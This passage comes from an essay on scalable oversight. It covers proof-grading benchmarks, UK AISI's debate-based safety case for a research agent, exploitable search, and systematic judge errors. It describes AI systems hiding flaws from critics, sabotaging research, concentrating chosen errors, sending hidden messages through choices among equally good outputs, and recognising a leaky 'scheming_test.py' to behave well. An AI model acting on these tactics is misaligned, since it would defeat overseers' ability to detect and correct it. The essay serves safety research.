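In the finished set, 24 of the 154 solutions with the right answer (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. The early round was too small to give a precise rate of disagreement, but it shows why a checker's score for locating errors needs to be compared with how often humans agree. If two careful readers name the same step less than half the time, a checker that matches one of them 60% of the time may be as good as the labels can measure.

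Disagreement about which step contains the error also affects how to state the guarantee. Many arguments go wrong gradually. For example, one step may introduce an ambiguous term and the next rely on the wrong meaning, so readers can reasonably blame either. A flag on either step would probably be enough for a judge who wants to repair the argument. A guarantee that allowed the flag to be one step away from the labelled error would be easier to test and nearly as useful.

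### Grading whole proofs

Contest proofs are a harder test because they have no final answer to check. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues asked models to write full proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and told them that human judges would grade every step. The reasoning models of the time did well on contests with numerical answers but earned few points for these proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2's contest proofs made that result outdated before the end of the year, at least as a measure of what models can prove.

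*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) studied whether models can grade such proofs, using 435 proofs that leading models of that year wrote for 145 competition problems. It reports that model graders are sensitive to the choice of model, the prompt, the marking scheme and any other material the grader receives. A developer could therefore get quite different error rates from the same proofs by changing the grader's instructions.

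The most recent results are in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO problems. Each error should lower the grade by a certain number of points, and this gave them 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. Models then graded these solutions either with a correct solution and a marking scheme (the full setting) or with only the problem and the solution to grade (the blind setting).

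The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference in grades counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 in the full setting or exceeded 0.53 in the blind setting.

The blind setting, where the grader has no correct solution or marking scheme, is the relevant one for scalable oversight. The difficult task is to check work on problems that nobody else has solved, where the grader has to decide for itself what a complete proof needs.

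Even with the marking scheme, several models graded too high. Ospanov and colleagues took the most common grade from 16 attempts by each model. On average, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave 1.4 points too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 about 2.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. On a seven-point scale, two extra points can hide a serious gap in a proof. Some of these models already had successors when the paper came out, so the best graders may now be more accurate than these figures suggest.

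A method that resembles debate improved the grades. A model writes a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7, then judges these defences over 16 rounds, returning more often to the promising ones. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and average over-grading fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's grading hardly changed. The method also needs the correct solution and marking scheme, so it doesn't help in the blind setting.

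All seven measures in the study compare grades. Suppose a proof deserves 5 points because it uses a lemma without checking its conditions. A grader who overlooks this but takes off 2 points for an imaginary gap elsewhere still matches the expert's grade. Each planted error came with a written justification of the lost points, so the data could support a test of whether graders named the right flaw, but the published scores don't include one.

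### Errors that someone wants to hide

In nearly all these tests, the researchers already know the flaw, and the critic has no reason to keep quiet about it. A low score is informative under these conditions, because a critic that can't find a planted error when it tries will not protect a judge in harder cases. A high score gives the average rate at which the critic finds errors like those in the test.

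That average can fall sharply when an author chooses errors to get past the critic. Suppose a critic names 80% of the flaws in a benchmark. If an honest author makes similar mistakes, the critic will catch about 80% of those too. But a dishonest author with a copy of the critic can test ten flawed versions of a solution and submit one that passes. If the critic misses each flaw independently with probability 20%, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their dataset may differ from those of deceptive models or models trained in debate. They suggest that future datasets include errors from adversarial training, which is how Kirchner and colleagues trained their sneaky prover.

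The critic may also have a reason to hide a flaw, for example if it is a copy of the model that wrote the solution and has the same aims. If a critic in a benchmark doesn't report an error, the natural explanation is that it didn't find the error or couldn't express it, but a critic with a motive may have found the error and left it out. Its report would look the same either way. Naming 90% of planted errors shows that a model can report flaws, but not that it will when a report would count against it.

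Debate is meant to deal with this by rewarding the opponent for exposing flaws, but the experiments provide little evidence on whether that reward would be enough. Most of them prompted models to play an honest or dishonest role, without training them to win. Khan and colleagues point out that their models had already been trained towards honesty and debate might work less well with deceptive ones. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that such training may have handicapped their dishonest debaters. The benchmark results from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues depend on the assumption that current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well.

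Developers could test concealment more directly by training a model to protect a particular kind of flaw in its own work, using a copy of it as the critic, and measuring how large a reward it takes to get the copy to report the flaw. They would know where the flaws were, so they could tell whether a critic that reported nothing had left out a flaw or had none to report. But they would have chosen what the model hides and trained it to do so. A model that came to hide flaws without such deliberate training might hide kinds they hadn't thought to plant.

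## Which guarantee a safety case needs

Before developers deploy an AI system, they have to decide whether they can tolerate the errors its critics and judges will miss. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which UK AISI published in May 2025, outlines such an argument for a system that could cause serious harm but, the developer claims, won't. The details are hypothetical, and the sketch is partly meant to identify what evidence is still missing.

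The sketch argues that the system is honest. UK AISI chose honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a plan is dangerous. But the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so its central guarantee is answer-level.

### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

The system in the sketch is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. One copy gives advice and can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question, and it works for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main worry is research sabotage, such as faked data, misleading experiments or bugs in the code.

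The developers train the system by prover-estimator debate and continue the training during use. They must then defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

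The first claim is about rewards, so it needs neither guarantee. It fails if a debater could make a strong objection but never tries it, because training then can't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and UK AISI says it doesn't yet know how to rule it out.

The second claim is an answer-level bound, but defending it requires some evidence about arguments. Since nobody can check the system's answers directly, UK AISI's sketch compares them with those of an imaginary computation, M, which expands every argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human judge on every branch. The developers must show that trained debaters give nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true. M can include some invalid steps as long as they don't change its answers. One danger is that a term changes meaning between subclaims, as "the iceberg" did in the debates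 between people. Each subclaim can look right to a judge who sees it alone, even though the whole argument is invalid. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

The third claim also requires only correct answers, though some of the questions are about single steps. Debates during use are about whether each of the agent's actions is the right next one. Checking each action gives the finished paper some protection, but a low error rate per step can still leave most papers flawed. If a run has 2,000 actions and each has a 0.1% chance of being bad, about 86% of runs contain at least one bad action.

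The argument itself starts to matter in the fourth claim. The developers must show that sabotage would take some number of bad actions, Z, and that a single run is very unlikely to contain that many. To check the finished paper more strictly, they also train a copy of the system to answer questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?", debate the paper n times, and use the paper only if it passes every time.

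This comes close to requiring an argument-level guarantee. A single untrue claim makes the paper fail, so Li and colleagues' lower bound for checking every step probably applies here too, unless the debaters already know where the error is. Repeating the debate helps only with errors that some of the debates would catch, and the same limit applies to DeepSeekMath-V2's repeated reports on each proof. UK AISI also acknowledges that a paper could pass while making true but subtly misleading claims.

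### A true conclusion from a leaky test

Suppose the developers ask the agent whether their current model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. The agent writes a test, runs it and reports that the model isn't scheming, which is true. But it saved the test as "scheming_test.py", and the model could see the file name. A scheming model could have recognized the test and behaved well, so the result is no evidence either way. Later, another team uses the same test on a stronger model that is scheming. The model passes, and the team concludes that it is safe.

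*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the file name as an example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, and warns that reviewers may struggle to spot such mistakes.

Accepting the first report is not an error under an answer-level guarantee, but it is under an argument-level guarantee, because the model's passing doesn't support the claim that it isn't scheming, and nobody flagged that step.

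If the developers only had to decide what to do with the current model, and nobody would reuse the reasoning, a correct answer was enough, even one that people couldn't follow. Insisting on a valid argument could have made them lose that answer, because some good judgements are hard to justify step by step. UK AISI's sketch mentions research taste as a possible example. The legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues found is a similar trade-off in training.

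Answer-level guarantees are also easier to train for, because they need no step labels, and easier to prove. In the earlier example of a debate with three levels, where each claim splits into 99 subclaims, guaranteeing the answer took a few hundred human judgements, while checking that every step was valid took nearly one judgement for each of the 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

A defender of answer-level guarantees could add that the harm comes from the second report, whose answer is wrong, so the protocol should usually reject it if the guarantee holds there too. But the debaters can now cite the first report. Its conclusion was true and it passed review, so a judge has good reason to treat the test as reliable. Because of the hidden flaw, trusting the test is a mistake, and the answer-level guarantee assumes that judges rarely make such mistakes.

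The main argument for an argument-level guarantee is that the second team reused the test, not the conclusion. Researchers constantly reuse one another's code, data and measurements. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow when AI agents start inventing their own measures of alignment, because a flaw in a measure affects every study that optimizes for that measure.

A judge who reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may also get the next case wrong. For example, a judge who approves the first report only because the current model seems harmless would have no way to notice the problem when the next model is dangerous. The FindTheFlaws results suggest this concern is realistic, since models often rejected flawed solutions without identifying the error that experts had marked.

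The third argument is that flaws can stay hidden in work that passes review. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the remaining errors to concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A clean review would then be weaker evidence for an AI-written report than for a human one.

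Checking only what someone is about to reuse takes less work than checking every step. Before running the test again, the second team could hold a debate on whether it would detect a model that was trying to hide its scheming. The correct answer is no, so an answer-level guarantee covers the flaw. This takes one extra debate for each reused item, but it works only if the team realizes what it is reusing. If later agents copy the habit of giving tests revealing names, nobody may think to hold a debate about it.

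Even if every paper is sound, developers can still reach a wrong conclusion when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in 10 million cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and all ten fail when it is, they all miss it at least 5% of the time. An argument-level guarantee would have to cover this final step of combining the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues say existing oversight protocols don't handle such correlations satisfactorily.

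### When a system can choose its errors

UK AISI worries that an advanced model might control which questions it gets wrong, and this matters most for the fourth claim. Suppose sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. For the agent with 2,000 actions per run and an error rate of 0.1%, random errors would reach that number about once in 20,000 runs. But an agent that can choose its errors could make none in four runs and ten in the fifth, sabotaging a fifth of its runs with the same average error rate.

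For this reason, UK AISI's sketch treats every error as if the system had chosen the most harmful action available. Let r be the most harm a single decision can do, k the number of decisions between training updates, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with an aligned system, the total harm is then at most on the order of

r k √T + r ε′ T

The first term covers the harm done before training can adapt, and the second covers the errors that remain after training. With an error rate of 0.1%, a million decisions could include a thousand that are as harmful as possible. This may be acceptable if r is small and the harms simply add up, but it isn't if ten minor actions together can ruin a research programme, so the developers also need an estimate of Z.

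Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. UK AISI notes that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do. Continued training doesn't solve this if the system misbehaves only where the judge can't detect it.

In high-stakes uses, a few errors are enough to cause a disaster, so the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because retraining would come too late to prevent one. UK AISI suggests debating many candidate actions before the system takes one. It also finds it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about the most harmful actions, but offers no evidence for this.

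Switching to an argument-level guarantee wouldn't help if it also held only on average, because the agent could put its few unflagged errors in the steps that matter most. A bound that holds for each question separately, like the one Li and colleagues prove, gives the agent much less room to choose where its errors go.

### Harmful choices among correct answers

A system can also do harm without making any errors. Suppose the agent could recommend any of twenty worthwhile experiments. It might give good reasons for each one it picks but always leave out the one that would expose the leaky test. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. When many answers earn nearly the full reward, a misaligned system can use its choice among them to pursue another goal or send hidden messages. Choosing one of 1,024 equally good reports can convey 10 bits, so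 a hundred such reports can convey 1,000 bits, even if every sentence in them is true.

One remedy is to make the system choose at random, but simply rewarding variety isn't enough. A model could vary the names of the variables in a program and leave the same security hole in every version. Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil".
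2. Alice produces an output without seeing the classifier.
3. Alice wins if the classifier doesn't label her output evil. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar-scoring output that it doesn't label evil.

Alice doesn't know what Bob will object to, so she does best by spreading her choices widely. At equilibrium, with unlimited computing power, she chooses uniformly at random among the high-scoring outputs. If every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score, at least half of her outputs are good. That guarantee is weak for a single report but more useful against sabotage that requires many bad reports. If a plan needs ten independently chosen reports to all be bad, and each is bad half the time, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time.

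A commenter objected that Bob could also choose classifiers that label good outputs evil, which might push a well-behaved Alice into producing bad ones. A reply argues that most high-scoring outputs are harmless, so an Alice who spreads her choices evenly will rarely do harm. The main aim is to stop her from pursuing the same hidden goal across many tasks. The reply concedes that making harmful outputs rare enough for high-stakes use would require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden security holes in code.

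Another proposal in the comments is to penalize the system for departing from what a careful human would have written. This would discourage strange choices directly, but it requires a supply of human work and could limit the system to human ability. In August 2025, UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* still listed a simple benchmark for the problem among questions on which the institute knew of no earlier work.

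### Questions the judge gets wrong

If every judge believes file names can't affect a test, Bob gains nothing by pointing out "scheming_test.py", and training teaches both debaters to ignore it. An argument-level guarantee then fails in the same way as an answer-level one, because the protocol relies on the judge to say which steps are valid. Training over many rounds tends to cancel out judges' random mistakes, but not the mistakes they share.

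UK AISI's sketch suggests measuring such errors in trial debates on subjects like mathematics, where researchers know the answers. Judges who do well in these trials may still do badly on questions with no known answer. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) explores a way to tolerate some of these errors without knowing where they are. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of some set of questions. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

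Deciding which set of questions to use is difficult. Suppose judges are wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask them, or 10,000 out of a million. If a debate needs only 100 judgements, the debaters might steer it so that all 100 come from those 10,000. The judges would then be wrong every time, even though the assumption about normal questions was true. Developers could instead consider only the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume that judges answer nearly all of them correctly.

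A reader asked in the comments how anyone could measure ε when the true answers are unknown. The reply suggests using larger teams of experts with more time where possible. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly. Choosing ε this way would make it as cautious as the protocol allows, but wouldn't ensure that it covers the judges' real errors. Bob's allowance can also defeat honest arguments. If he chooses the unreliable questions after seeing what the debate is about, he may be able to reject every judgement Alice needs.

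### The agenda in 2026

The 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the sketch, gives more attention to unintentional errors. They point out that current protocols assume a person can judge each subclaim correctly. In alignment research, experts will still disagree about many subclaims, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different one. Breaking up a problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how often this is true.

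In June 2026, Irving, Pfau and others announced a new non-profit, Resolution, to work on this and other approaches to alignment. They still hope to prove that training would make unsafe behaviour rare, given enough time and data. They don't expect to prove this for neural networks themselves, so the theorems will rest on assumptions about training. They add that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria, which is the sketch's first claim. As of October 2026, UK AISI's series of posts on debate contained the original sketch but no revised version.

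UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists an open problem that could change the guarantee. Current theorems guarantee nothing when a question can't be answered correctly through debate. A theorem about honesty might ensure that the system at least gives its best guess. UK AISI first suggests defining honesty roughly as follows: no small test, even one that can consult the system, should be much better than chance at telling the system's correct results from its incorrect ones. An agent that knew its answer was wrong would fail this definition, while one that had made an innocent mistake could meet it. But if "correct" refers only to the final answer, an agent that knew about the leaky file name and kept quiet could also meet it, because the current model isn't scheming.
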